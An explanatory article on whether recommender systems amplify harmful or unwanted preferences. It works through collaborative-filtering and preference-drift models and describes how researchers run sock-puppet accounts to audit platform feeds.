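# Whether Recommender Systems Learn Unwanted Preferences and Amplify Harmful Content, and How to Test It with Sock-Puppet Accounts

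## How recommenders infer what people want, and what amplification means

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting what that user will engage with. Recommenders fill the home screens of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, and similar software picks films on Netflix and products on Amazon. On early Facebook and Twitter, people saw posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how resharing first let posts spread beyond the original poster's followers, and how platforms later began to pick posts from anywhere on the platform, based on predicted engagement. TikTok's "For You" page is the best-known feed of that kind.

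For most interests this is harmless, as when someone who lingers on cooking videos gets more of them. But the same method can also recommend self-harm content, extremist propaganda or sexualised material, because a system can predict that someone will keep watching without any information about what the videos show. Researchers, journalists and regulators use test accounts to look for this, and their conclusions often conflict. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because they measure different things and call them all amplification.

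### The loop

X, formerly Twitter, has published code and documentation for its feed. When someone opens the "For You" tab, according to X (2026), the system first gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows, plus posts from the rest of the platform that a similarity search matches to the person's history. Filters then remove some of these, such as posts the person has already seen and posts from blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a model estimates the probability that the person will take each of fifteen actions, such as liking the post, replying to it, lingering on it, reporting it, or following or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is positive for a like and negative for a block, and adds up the results. The posts with the highest totals go to the top of the feed.

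The weights strongly affect how posts rank. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a long look counts 2 and a report counts −50. A post with a 5% chance of a like, a 40% chance of a long look and a 0.2% chance of a report scores 0.05 + 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.75. A post with a 20% chance of a like, a 10% chance of a long look and no chance of a report scores 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, so it ranks lower even though it is four times as likely to be liked.

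The person then likes one post, scrolls past another and stares at a third, and these reactions are added to the history the model uses to make its next predictions. TikTok describes much the same sequence for its feed, with an extra check that swaps out neighbouring videos if they are too alike, for instance because they share a sound.

Platforms use engagement because they can measure it immediately for every item. The system can record whether a user finished a video, but nobody can trace the user's loyalty a year later back to that video. The definition of engagement differs between platforms and changes over time. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to expected watch time. The Knight First Amendment Institute blames the ranking by clicks for widespread misleading and sexualised thumbnails.

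### Signals, and how much the system knows about content

Explicit signals are deliberate feedback, such as a like, a follow, or a tap on "Not Interested". Implicit signals are behaviour that the system reads as feedback, such as watching to the end or skipping. TikTok uses both. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, note that users have to long-press or open the share menu to reach "Not Interested", whereas everyone who opens the app gives implicit signals whether they mean to or not. Implicit signals are also ambiguous, because people sometimes watch things they don't want to see more of.

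Collaborative filtering turns such signals into recommendations by predicting a user's interest in an item from the behaviour of users with similar histories. TikTok gives the example that if you and a stranger have both engaged with the same two videos, the system may predict that you will engage with a third video the stranger engaged with. The system can make this prediction without knowing what any of the three videos shows. A recommender is content-agnostic if it learns only from who engaged with what, and not from what the items show or say.

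Platforms have a commercial reason to rely on behaviour. *Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023) describes a YouTube ranking model that identified each video by a random string. Replacing these strings with content embeddings (numerical summaries of what is in a video) significantly reduced the quality of the ranking. The random identifiers let the model memorise how people respond to each particular video, which contributes a lot to ranking quality.

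Still, no large platform ignores content entirely. TikTok lists hashtags, soundtrack and video length among its inputs, and screens uploads before they can enter the feed. X says it has removed every hand-built feature and lets its model infer relevance from engagement history, yet its May 2026 release also included a service that sorts posts into categories and checks them for spam and policy violations. Some platforms now build content into the item identifiers themselves. *IDs That Mean Something* (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026) describes these semantic IDs, which are codes built mainly from an item's content so that similar items get similar codes, and cites deployments at Google, Kuaishou and Meta.

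So "content-agnostic" is a matter of degree, and it matters at which step a recommender uses content. A filter at upload can keep an item out, while content features inside the prediction model improve its predictions of engagement. Semantic IDs help with items that nobody has watched yet, and there is no obvious reason why they would help only with harmless topics. A model that detects a new video's similarity to self-harm videos a user has lingered on could recommend it sooner than a purely behavioural model would.

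### Preferences nobody should serve

An unwanted preference is an inferred interest that the user would reject on reflection, or that the platform or society does not want served to anyone. These conditions are separate, and different people decide whether each one is met.

A person who is trying to stop gambling may still feel drawn to betting videos and pause on them, and the feed then fills with betting. The recommender may correctly predict what they will watch, but the inferred preference is unwanted because they would reject it if asked. Kaplan and colleagues tested sports betting, cooking and fitness, and cite research that links sports betting to addiction.

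An adult whose viewing suggests a sexual interest in children may be entirely happy with the feed and say so in a survey. Whether the feed is acceptable still depends on the law and the platform's rules, which protect the children and everyone else. The videos may even be ordinary family footage that breaks no rule. In that case, the harm comes from collecting them and showing them one after another to this viewer, so removing bad videos would not prevent it.

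There is decent evidence that people engage with content they don't endorse, though it comes from studies of politics and personal values rather than addiction. Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about the tweets at the top of their feeds in February 2023, and found that users did not prefer the political tweets that engagement ranking had picked for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the feeds of 715 X users with their answers to a questionnaire on values (*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into the "For You" feed than posts in line with them, according to a summary by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees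 With You*, 2026). Asking people what they value might therefore help the gambler, but it would do nothing about the viewer who likes what they are getting.

Much of the material at issue is borderline content, which a platform's rules allow but which comes close to breaking them or does harm when repeated. *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, by Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook (2021), treats near-nudity as borderline and describes downranking such videos (moving them lower in the feed without removing them) for users who kept seeing a lot of them.

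### Four things that can happen to one account

Marta, a hypothetical user, used to bet on football but has given it up. She opens a new account on a video app and follows some old friends, a few of whom post betting tips. She doesn't like any videos or search for anything, but she watches match predictions to the end.

Personalisation is any change in a feed in response to a user's signals. By the next evening, Marta's feed has more football, more match predictions and fewer make-up tutorials. These changes are all personalisation, and the app is meant to make most of them.

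A kind of content is amplified when its share rises above a stated baseline. If betting videos go from a few of the videos Marta sees to a fifth of them, that may be amplification, depending on the baseline.

Escalation is a move toward more extreme content than the user has engaged with. Marta has only watched match predictions, but her feed now shows her videos of people betting their rent on a single game. Betting videos could remain a fifth of her feed throughout, so a researcher who only counted them would miss the escalation. A feed can also fill up with mild match predictions without escalating.

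The last change is in Marta's own preferences. After some weeks she wants to bet again, looks up odds and reinstalls a betting app. A record of her feed alone cannot show this change. Theoretical models of the feedback loop include such drift, and there is experimental evidence that a feed can change people's views and behavior. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned X users in 2023 to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted toward conservative positions on policy and current events and followed more conservative activists. Moving people the other way did not produce a matching shift back.

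### Amplified compared with what?

In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) found three meanings of "amplification" in use: that an item reached more people than it would have under some other design, that the platform showed it at all, or that the user saw it without asking. The first is more useful than the other two. The second adds nothing to the word "distributed", and the third covers nearly everything a recommender does, since people use recommenders to find things they did not know to ask for. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) ask anyone who claims amplification to name the content, the baseline, the outcome and the time span, and to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of user behaviour. They add that no baseline is neutral. EU DisinfoLab (2025) still called the term poorly defined and inconsistently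 documented.

Say that 20 of every 100 videos in Marta's feed this week concern betting. The other figures below are invented too.

| Comparison | Betting videos per 100 | Marta's 20 per 100 counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's own feed in her first two days | 5 | amplified fourfold |
| A control account in the same week | 8 | amplified two and a half times |
| A chronological feed from the accounts Marta follows | 25 | reduced by a fifth |
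| What Marta would have watched with no recommender | 40 | reduced by half |

The account's earlier feed is the easiest baseline to obtain, because the researcher already has it. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) uses an account's initial phase, before its feed has visibly adapted, as one of two baselines. This comparison can't separate personalisation from changes that affect everyone. If a football tournament started this week and betting videos rose in every feed, the researcher would wrongly attribute the whole rise to Marta's behaviour. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) instead compares the share of recommended items that carry a content warning with the share in the user's own history. It finds that personalised methods amplified such items less than a plain list of popular items or a random pick. But low amplification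 on this measure doesn't mean that the recommendations are harmless, because a system scores zero if it gives a troubled user the same share of gore as before.

A control account is one that researchers treat identically except that it does not show the interest being tested. It is exposed to the tournament too, so the gap shrinks from fourfold to two and a half times. The remaining gap is the effect of Marta's signals, so this comparison measures personalisation toward betting. It cannot detect whether a platform pushes betting on everybody, because the control account would get the same push.

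A chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first, is a suitable baseline for X, which offers both chronological and ranked feeds. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept 1% of its users on the old timeline, and researchers later used them to compare how far politicians' tweets reached under each system. Milli and colleagues found that ranking raised the anger expressed in tweets by 0.47 standard deviations compared with a chronological feed. But a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often and has no defence against spam, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that YouTube, Netflix and Spotify have no similarly natural baseline. Engagement in one feed can also alter what the platform serves in the other, and *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) has to deal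 with this spillover when it compares X's two feeds. The algorithm can also change the chronological feed by influencing whom people follow. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, people whom the researchers had switched to the algorithmic feed ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds, because they had followed new accounts in the meantime. If the algorithm had led Marta to follow the tipsters, their posts would also appear in her chronological feed, and comparing the two feeds would understate the algorithm's effect.

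The comparison with no recommender at all comes closest to what most people mean by cause. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) applies the idea to topics. If a topic would make up 25% of a user's viewing when they choose freely from the whole catalogue, but makes up 50% with the recommender, the recommender has amplified it. This measure is based on what people watch, whereas Stray and colleagues would count what they are shown.

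Researchers can't observe what people would choose without recommendations, so they have to estimate it. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) had automated accounts replay 60 videos from a real person's history. One account then watched that person's next 60 videos, while others followed YouTube's recommendations. The accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was largest when the real person watched a lot of far-right videos. However, the people whose histories were used could see YouTube's recommendations throughout, so their choices weren't independent of the recommender.

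A baseline built on free choice has a deeper problem with unwanted preferences, because it treats a compulsion as a taste. The figure of 40 in the table is what Marta would watch on impulse, and the stronger her compulsion, the more betting a feed can serve and still count as moderating. If asked on a calm morning, she would say 0, and by that standard any betting in the feed counts as unlimited amplification. For the adult drawn to children, what they would otherwise have watched is the wrong baseline.

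### Standing in for Marta

Most of these comparisons need a second copy of Marta, which is impossible with a real person but possible with a sock-puppet account, a test account that a script, a language model or a person runs as an invented user. Researchers first have the account show an interest so that the recommender can learn it, which is called seeding, and they run a control account alongside. Some also use account cloning. Kaplan and colleagues, for example, gave several new TikTok accounts the same recorded viewing history, so that the accounts differed only in what they did next. Researchers can use sock puppets to detect personalisation, amplification and escalation, because all three happen in the feed. But a sock puppet has no wish to quit gambling and no urge to start again, so researchers have to study people to learn how the feed affects Marta herself.

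## How a recommender that ignores content can learn a taste for harmful material

Suppose a video app has six videos and six users, and its records contain nothing except who watched which video to the end.

| | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Video 4 | Video 5 | Video 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | ✓ | ✓ | | | | |
| Ben | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| Cleo | ✓ | | ✓ | | | |
| Dan | | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
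| Eva | | | | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Finn | | | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ |

Videos 1 and 2 are about cooking, video 3 shows match highlights, video 4 is a match prediction, and videos 5 and 6 are betting tips. None of this is in the app's records. Marta joins and watches video 4.

*Study of a bias in the offline evaluation of a recommendation algorithm* (2015) describes a classic form of collaborative filtering that recommends whatever is most common among people who share an item with the user. Of the three people who watched video 4, two also watched video 5, two watched video 6, one watched video 3, and none watched the cooking videos, so betting tips are at the top of Marta's list after a single view.

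Plain counts favour videos that everybody watches. Cosine similarity corrects for this by dividing the number of people who watched both videos by the square root of the product of the two audiences. Videos 4 and 5 share two viewers and have audiences of three and two, so their similarity is 2/√6, or 0.82. Videos 4 and 6 also score 0.82. The highlights score 1/√9, or 0.33, and the cooking videos score 0. If Marta then watches video 5, the app can add up each remaining video's similarity to the two she has seen. Video 6 gets 0.82 + 0.50 = 1.32, while the highlights stay at 0.33.

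The app could also compare users instead of videos. *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation* (2021) includes such a method, which scores an item by adding up how similar the user is to each like-minded user who chose it. After Marta's first view, video 5 scores 1.28, video 6 scores 1.15 and the highlights score 0.58, so betting again ranks first.

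These numbers would be the same if videos 5 and 6 were about baking bread, or about self-harm. Marta's list would also be the same if a thousand more people joined and watched only cooking, even though betting would then be a tiny fraction of all viewing. Dan, Eva and Finn have already linked the three videos by watching them, so Marta only has to watch one.

So far the app has found a user's interest and catered to it, which is personalisation. Testing whether the feed and that interest then reinforce each other requires a model in which both can change.

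### The model

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, built such a model at Facebook and Harvard. It is the mathematics behind the Facebook summary by Bhagat and colleagues. Their recommender uses matrix factorisation, which compresses a table like the one above into short lists of numbers. Each video has a list of features x, each user has a profile u of the same length, and the video's score for that user is

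s = u·x

which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. The system predicts that the user will like the video with probability σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%.

The system then picks a video at random, with higher-scoring videos more likely to come up:

f(x) = e^(βs) / (the sum of e^(βs) over all videos)

This is the softmax function, and β sets how strongly it favours high scores. If two videos score 1 and 0, the higher-scoring one is picked 62% of the time at β = 0.5 and 88% of the time at β = 2. At very high β, the system almost always picks the top video.

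After each recommendation the user either likes the video or doesn't, and the system corrects the profile by gradient descent, a standard way of reducing prediction error in small steps. Averaged over everything the system might have recommended, the correction is

new u = u + η · Σ f(x) · (π(x) − σ(s)) · x

Here η is the learning rate and π(x) is the true probability that the user likes the video. If people like a video more than the system predicted, the profile moves toward that video's features. If the predictions are right, the bracket is zero and the profile doesn't change.

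The remaining ingredient is the user. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that people lean a little further toward what already suits them and a little further away from what doesn't. They describe the lean with a drift function,

r(z) = K·z·e^(−z²)

where K ≈ 2.33 scales the largest value to 1. The drift is zero for a video the user is neutral about, peaks at a score of about 0.7, and fades for videos on which the user already has a firm opinion. A user is γ-sensitive if, for every video and at every step,

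π(x) − σ(s) = γ·α·r(s)

with γ between 0 and 1. The factor α is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, and it keeps π between 0 and 1. A larger γ means a more impressionable user.

### Why the profile keeps growing

With the drift in place, the update becomes

new u = u + Σ c(x)·(u·x)·x

where c(x) is a positive number that collects the learning rate, γ, K, α, the factor e^(−s²) and the chance of recommending the video.

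A fixed point is a profile that the update leaves unchanged, so the sum must be zero. Taking the dot product of the sum with u gives Σ c(x)·(u·x)², a sum of squares with positive weights, which is zero only if u·x is zero for every video. If the catalogue is varied enough to cover every direction of the feature space (formally, if XX⊤ has full rank, where X holds the features of all the videos), the only such profile is u = 0, for which the system predicts 50% for every video.

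The same sum of squares shows that this fixed point is unstable. The squared length of the new profile equals the old squared length, plus twice the sum of squares, plus the squared length of the correction. Both added terms are positive, so the profile gets longer at every step, however close to zero it started.

Suppose the only feature is betting, and the app has one betting video at x = 1 and one warning about gambling at x = −1. Marta leans slightly toward betting, with u = 0.1. Let γ = 0.5 and η = 1. The betting video scores 0.1, so the system predicts a like with probability 0.525. The drift is 2.33 × 0.1 × e^(−0.01), about 0.231, and α is 0.475. Marta's true probability of liking the video is therefore higher than predicted by 0.5 × 0.475 × 0.231, about 0.055, and the profile moves to about 0.155. The warning would raise the profile by the same amount, because Marta's probability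 of liking it is 0.055 lower than the system predicts.

| Step | Profile u | Predicted chance of liking the betting video | True chance | Betting's share of recommendations at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.155 | 54% | 62% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.236 | 56% | 67% | 72% |
| 3 | 0.351 | 59% | 74% | 80% |
| 4 | 0.500 | 62% | 79% | 88% |
| 5 | 0.672 | 66% | 83% | 94% |
| 10 | 1.276 | 78% | 85% | 99% |

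The feed changes faster than Marta does. After ten steps, the true chance that Marta likes the betting video has risen from 58% to 85%, while the video's share of the recommendations has risen from 60% to 99%. At β = 0.5, the profile would follow the same path, but the share would reach only 78%.

Growth can continue forever and still become negligible. In this example, the largest jump comes between steps 4 and 5, and by the time u reaches 3, a further step adds about 0.00002. The proof establishes the direction of change but not its speed, which Kalimeris and colleagues leave as an open question.

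They also state the stronger result that, if the features are uncorrelated, every video's score moves further from zero at each step. The published proof doesn't establish this for a realistic catalogue. It treats X⊤X as the identity matrix, but the assumption is only that XX⊤ is the identity, and both can be only if there are exactly as many videos as features. With three videos and two features, a barely liked video can become disliked because a strongly liked video pulls the profile away from it. The result about the profile as a whole still holds.

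### Rare videos and the bridge to them

Kalimeris and colleagues then simulated the system with fifteen features, using two artificial catalogues of 100,000 items and real ratings of films from MovieLens and songs from Yahoo. In every case the profile grew, predicted chances of liking an item moved toward 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on the items that had best matched the user's starting profile. Recommendations concentrated faster at higher β, and more sensitive users saw larger effects.

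One artificial catalogue represents a platform with little problematic content. The 99% of items that are ordinary have feature values between −1 and 0.8, and the 1% that are problematic have every feature value between 0.8 and 1. The simulated users start with a positive preference value for every feature, so they are inclined toward the problematic items. Kalimeris and colleagues lowered the share of problematic items in stages from 1% to 0.1%, and at each stage the chance of recommending one still rose as the user kept interacting.

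Rarity helps so little because of the softmax formula. For a user with 0.15 on each of the fifteen features and β set to 1, problematic items at 1% prevalence get about 8% of the recommendations from the start, and about 43% if the feature values double to 0.3. At 0.1% prevalence, the shares are about 0.9% and 7%. Prevalence is only a multiplier in the formula, while the score is in an exponent, so a growing profile soon outweighs a tenfold cut in supply.

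Ordinary items that closely matched the user's starting profile acted as a "bridge", as Kalimeris and colleagues call it. When the user likes one of them, the profile grows in the same direction, which raises the scores of the problematic items before the system has shown any. Kalimeris and colleagues suggest that on a real platform the bridge could be borderline content. In the table of six videos, Marta's match prediction is the bridge. In a smaller simulation with two features, where the rare items made up 10% of the catalogue, a system with β = 0.5 had mostly reached the border between ordinary and rare items after 100 steps. With β = 2 it had begun to concentrate on the rare ones.

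This set-up makes the outcome likely, though. The problematic items are high on all fifteen features and the user is positive on all fifteen, so no other items in the catalogue suit this user better. The simulation is therefore informative about someone with a strong affinity for the material, but much less so about the average person. Chance also affects the results. When Kalimeris and colleagues replaced the averaged update with thirty actual recommendations at a time and random yes-or-no reactions, the profiles still grew, but the narrowing of the feed was less evident and varied enormously between runs.

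### What the result depends on

The central assumption is the drift. If γ is zero, the system's predictions are correct on average, and every profile is a fixed point. The feed would then be stable, but it could still be full of self-harm videos. A recommender that predicts well will give a bad feed to a person with a firm unwanted preference, even without a feedback loop.

The definition of drift is also stronger than it looks. It compares the user's true taste with the system's current estimate, not with what the user liked last week. Each time the estimate catches up, the model assumes that the user's taste has again moved slightly beyond it. The runaway growth follows almost directly from this assumption. The model also leaves out boredom, which would counteract that growth. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) point out in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* that people tire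 of very similar recommendations. The model's users also never get to choose between a problematic video and something better. In a simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, users who had that choice mostly passed over niche content, and the recommender could end up showing less of it.

The model also assumes that item features never change. Kalimeris and colleagues say these features may be classifier scores, for instance for violence or nudity, so the recommender need not ignore content. In the film and song simulations, the features came from ratings alone. The proof covers both kinds of features, so adding content features to a recommender does not by itself stop the loop.

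In a later model, Dean and Morgenstern let taste move toward a recommended item in proportion to how much the person already likes it, but they fix the length of the taste vector so that only its direction can change. This keeps the vector from growing without limit, but taste still converges on any item the person even mildly likes if the system keeps recommending it. If someone's alignment with an item starts at 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the step size is 0.1, the alignment reaches 0.70 after 24 recommendations of that item and exceeds 0.99 after 50. A platform that measured only engagement would mistake this change in the person's taste for its own success in finding the right item.

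Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, weaken the result further. In their model, taste moves part of the way toward each recommended item in smaller and smaller steps, so it stays within the range of what the catalogue offers and can settle. Where it settles depends on how strongly the system favours high scores, so the platform's settings partly determine whether the loop is dangerous. If we apply their equations to the betting video and the gambling warning, Marta's taste returns to neutral from any starting point when the system's parameter, which plays the role of β, is below 1. When the parameter is 2, a slight initial lean toward betting ends at 0.96, where 1 is a taste for nothing but the betting video.

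Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, add an inherent taste that pulls the user back at every step. Two of them also worked on the 2021 model. With this pull, and under a condition on the size of the vectors, the profile has exactly one resting point, so it no longer grows endlessly. Harm can still arise even though their recommender never shows harmful items, because users can find these elsewhere. Harmless items that resemble harmful ones shift the user's taste toward them, which makes the user more likely to seek out harmful ones. An app could remove every betting video and still sustain Marta's interest in betting by showing her match predictions.

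Chee and colleagues tested this on films, counting a film as harmful if its IMDb parental guide rated it "severe" in any category. Among action films, a recommender that assumed users' tastes were fixed led to a harmful choice 7.1% of the time, compared with 5.5% for one that accounted for drift in their tastes. Random recommendations did worst, at 16.2%, because users rejected them and chose other films.

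In all these models people really change. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) show in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* that the system's profile of a person can shift even when the person doesn't. They ran three algorithms on the MovieLens ratings of 6,040 users for twenty rounds. In each round they added some of the recommended films to the users' histories, favouring films near the top of the list. Recommendations became increasingly concentrated on popular films, and the mix of genres in users' histories drifted from its starting point. Mansoury and colleagues stress that this is a change in the record, not in anyone's intrinsic taste.

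The assumption that supply never reacts is probably the least realistic. Creators see what gets recommended and make more of it. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, prove that when users and creators both adapt, the system is guaranteed to polarise. Common ways of promoting diversity fail in their model, while restricting recommendations to the top few matches can prevent the polarisation. This seems to conflict with the 2021 simulations, in which favouring the top matches narrowed the feed faster. But those simulations follow one user through an unchanging catalogue, whereas Lin and colleagues study the diversity of the whole system. Findings also differ on whether promoting diversity helps. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026), which also lets both sides adapt and adds the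 influence of social networks, finds that balancing diversity against personalisation counteracts clustering. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simpler model in which only users' opinions change.

In all of these models, a small initial lean can become a large one if exposure shifts people's tastes toward what they see and the system strongly favours its best guesses, though the lean does not grow endlessly in every model. The mathematics cannot establish how strongly exposure shifts real people's tastes.

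### Films and fan fiction with content warnings

Data on real preferences seem at first to suggest the opposite, since personalised lists came out best in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*. One of its two datasets combines ratings of 32,604 films with 137 warnings from the website Does the Dog Die?, where users vote on whether a film contains, for example, gore or the death of a parent. The other covers 306,111 works of fan fiction, with 36 types of warning and about 46 million likes.

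Amplification@k divides a warning's share of a user's top k recommendations by its share of the user's history, and subtracts 1. If 20% of the films someone liked contain gore and 12 of the top 100 recommendations do, the result is 0.12/0.20 − 1, or −40%. The researchers calculated this for 1,000 random users from each dataset, with k = 100, and averaged over all the warnings. The "popular" list, which in fact ranked films by average rating, had the highest amplification for films, and the random list had the highest for fan fiction. Matrix factorisation had the lowest for both.

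An average over random users and all warnings can depend mostly on people who are recommended a little of something they never watch, and only slightly on people who are recommended even more of what already fills their history. If a warning never appears in someone's history, the researchers count it as appearing once, to avoid dividing by zero. For a person with 200 liked films, that is 0.5% of their history, so two films with that warning among 100 recommendations count as amplification of 300%. Someone whose history is 50% gore and whose recommendations are 60% gore scores only 20%.

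The personalised lists also predicted users' favourites poorly. When the researchers held back part of each user's history, a hundred lists of 100 films contained about two of the held-back favourites in total. For fan fiction, in a test on a tenth of the works, the personalised lists of 100 did no better than random ones, and the popularity list contained about thirteen times as many favourites. Because these recommenders had barely learned what people like, they provide little evidence about what happens when a recommender learns it well.

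The two results would be compatible even if the lists were accurate. The datasets study compares a single set of recommendations with a user's past. Nobody sees the recommendations or reacts to them, so no feedback loop can amplify anything. The study also averages over all users, whereas the simulation of rare content follows users inclined toward that content.

The table of six videos shows how both can be true. Ann, who watched only cooking, has four videos left, two of them betting tips, so a random pick would show her betting half the time. Cosine similarity gives both betting videos a score of zero and recommends the match highlights. Marta has watched one match prediction, and a random pick from her remaining five videos would be betting 40% of the time, but cosine similarity ranks betting tips first and second. Personalisation reduces Ann's exposure to betting tips but increases Marta's,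 so the average will look reassuring if most users are like Ann.

*LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) used large language models to reorder video recommendations according to users' histories. It looked separately at people in Marta's position, who had already watched extremist or conspiratorial videos. For these users, two of the three models moved such videos further up the list.

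## How to build and run the test accounts

A video app might show betting tips to users who never asked for them, or it might only keep showing them to users who have already shown an interest. Testing these two possibilities requires different accounts. An account that searches for betting tips on its first day can show how the feed responds to an interest, but not whether the feed would have introduced the topic unprompted.

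The researcher also has to decide what counts as betting content, preferably before seeing any results. Four members of Kaplan and colleagues' team separately labelled TikTok videos as on or off topic, and agreed almost perfectly for cooking, fitness and sports betting. But their on-topic videos came from the top search results, which are probably clear cases. A match prediction that mentions the odds is harder to label. Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, ran TikTok accounts interested in beauty, fitness, gaming and politics, but had to drop politics from the analysis because those feeds had filled up with AI-generated satire and disputes in Pakistani politics. Their software sometimes misjudged these videos, and people found them hard to label.

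### Creating and isolating the accounts

A fresh account has no history, so the researcher knows everything the platform could have learned from its behaviour. The account still needs an age, a sex and a location, which the platform learns in different ways. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, each account gave X a birth date at registration, had a display name that suggested a man or a woman, and connected from an IP address in the intended US state. If changing the display name doesn't change the feed, X may not use gender to choose posts, or it may not infer gender from display names.

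Solarova and colleagues compared minors with adults by creating pairs of accounts, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Both accounts in a pair had the same gender and interest, and ran at the same time through German network addresses. Because the age gap is small, a difference between the feeds is more likely to come from the users' legal status than from generational differences in taste.

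If two accounts share a phone, a browser or a network address, the platform may link them and mix their histories. Kaplan and colleagues ran each account on its own simulated phone, reset the phone's advertising identifier before each experiment, and denied the app access to contacts. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once and gave it an isolated browser with its own cookies (small files that let a website recognise a returning browser).

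The computers for that audit were physically in Kyrgyzstan. Most researchers instead use a proxy, a relay that makes traffic appear to come from somewhere else. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier TikTok audits and found that some of the proxies it used were not in the country the provider indicated. A researcher who doesn't check this may attribute one country's feed to another.

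### Showing an interest

An account can show an interest by searching, following people, or just watching some of the videos in its feed. Searching is the fastest. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts searched for their topic and watched the first 25 results. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, also used 25 videos per topic, but had a language model pick suitable ones from the search results. Their accounts watched, liked and bookmarked these videos, then waited a day before opening the feed to give TikTok time to take the new interest into account.

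An account that only watches videos comes closest to what Marta did, but this method is slow when the topic is rare. Among the first 200 videos, Kaplan and colleagues' unseeded accounts saw 17 about cooking and only three about sports betting. Because such an account can react only to what the app offers, it may need many sessions before the app has much to learn from.

After seeding, the account needs a rule for responding to each item it is shown. A common rule on TikTok is to watch on-topic videos to the end and skip everything else after a second or two. The rule has to signal more interest in on-topic videos than in others. Mosnar and colleagues found that accounts in earlier audits had sometimes watched a smaller share of the videos they were supposed to like than of the others, so TikTok may have learned the opposite of what the researchers intended.

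Sessions can end after a fixed time or a fixed number of videos. Solarova and colleagues chose an hour a day, the average time a TikTok user spends in the app. Over ten days the adult fitness account saw 2,341 videos and the teenage one saw 876, mainly because the adult's videos were shorter. The adult account had therefore given TikTok far more reactions to learn from. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this imbalance by stopping every account after 200 videos, although real users don't stop after a set number.

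### Controls and records

The treated and control accounts have to run at the same time, because the supply of videos changes constantly. In the YouTube experiments for *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* (2024), Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand kept the accounts they were comparing within seconds of each other at every step.

A control should also watch as much as the treated account does. Kaplan and colleagues' control skipped every video, so it differed from the betting account in both how much and what it watched. Part of any change in the betting account's feed could therefore be TikTok's response to a user who watches anything at all. A control that watched a similar number of gardening videos would rule this out.

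One pair of accounts is rarely enough. Mosnar and colleagues ran two TikTok accounts that behaved identically, and the hashtags on the videos in their feeds overlapped by only 10% on average. A treated account's feed can therefore differ greatly from its control's by chance alone. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* planned for 20 accounts in each condition, whereas Solarova and colleagues used a single pair for each interest.

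Finally, the researcher records everything the platform shows, including the items the account skips, which are needed to calculate what share of the feed was about betting. Saving each item's description, time, position in the feed and some frames of the video also lets others later apply a different definition of betting. Advertisements and livestreams need their own labels. Mosnar and colleagues found that about one item in four was an advertisement and one in twenty was a livestream, far more than in the audits they were repeating.

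### Scripts, language models and people

The simplest way to control an account is with a fixed script, such as one that watches any video with a certain hashtag. The script always reacts the same way to the same video, so its behaviour is easy to publish and repeat. But many videos have no hashtags, and people who post about sensitive topics often use code words to avoid moderation. Scripts also need upkeep. TikTok changed the structure of its web pages several times while Mosnar and colleagues were working, and their replication took about nine person-months.

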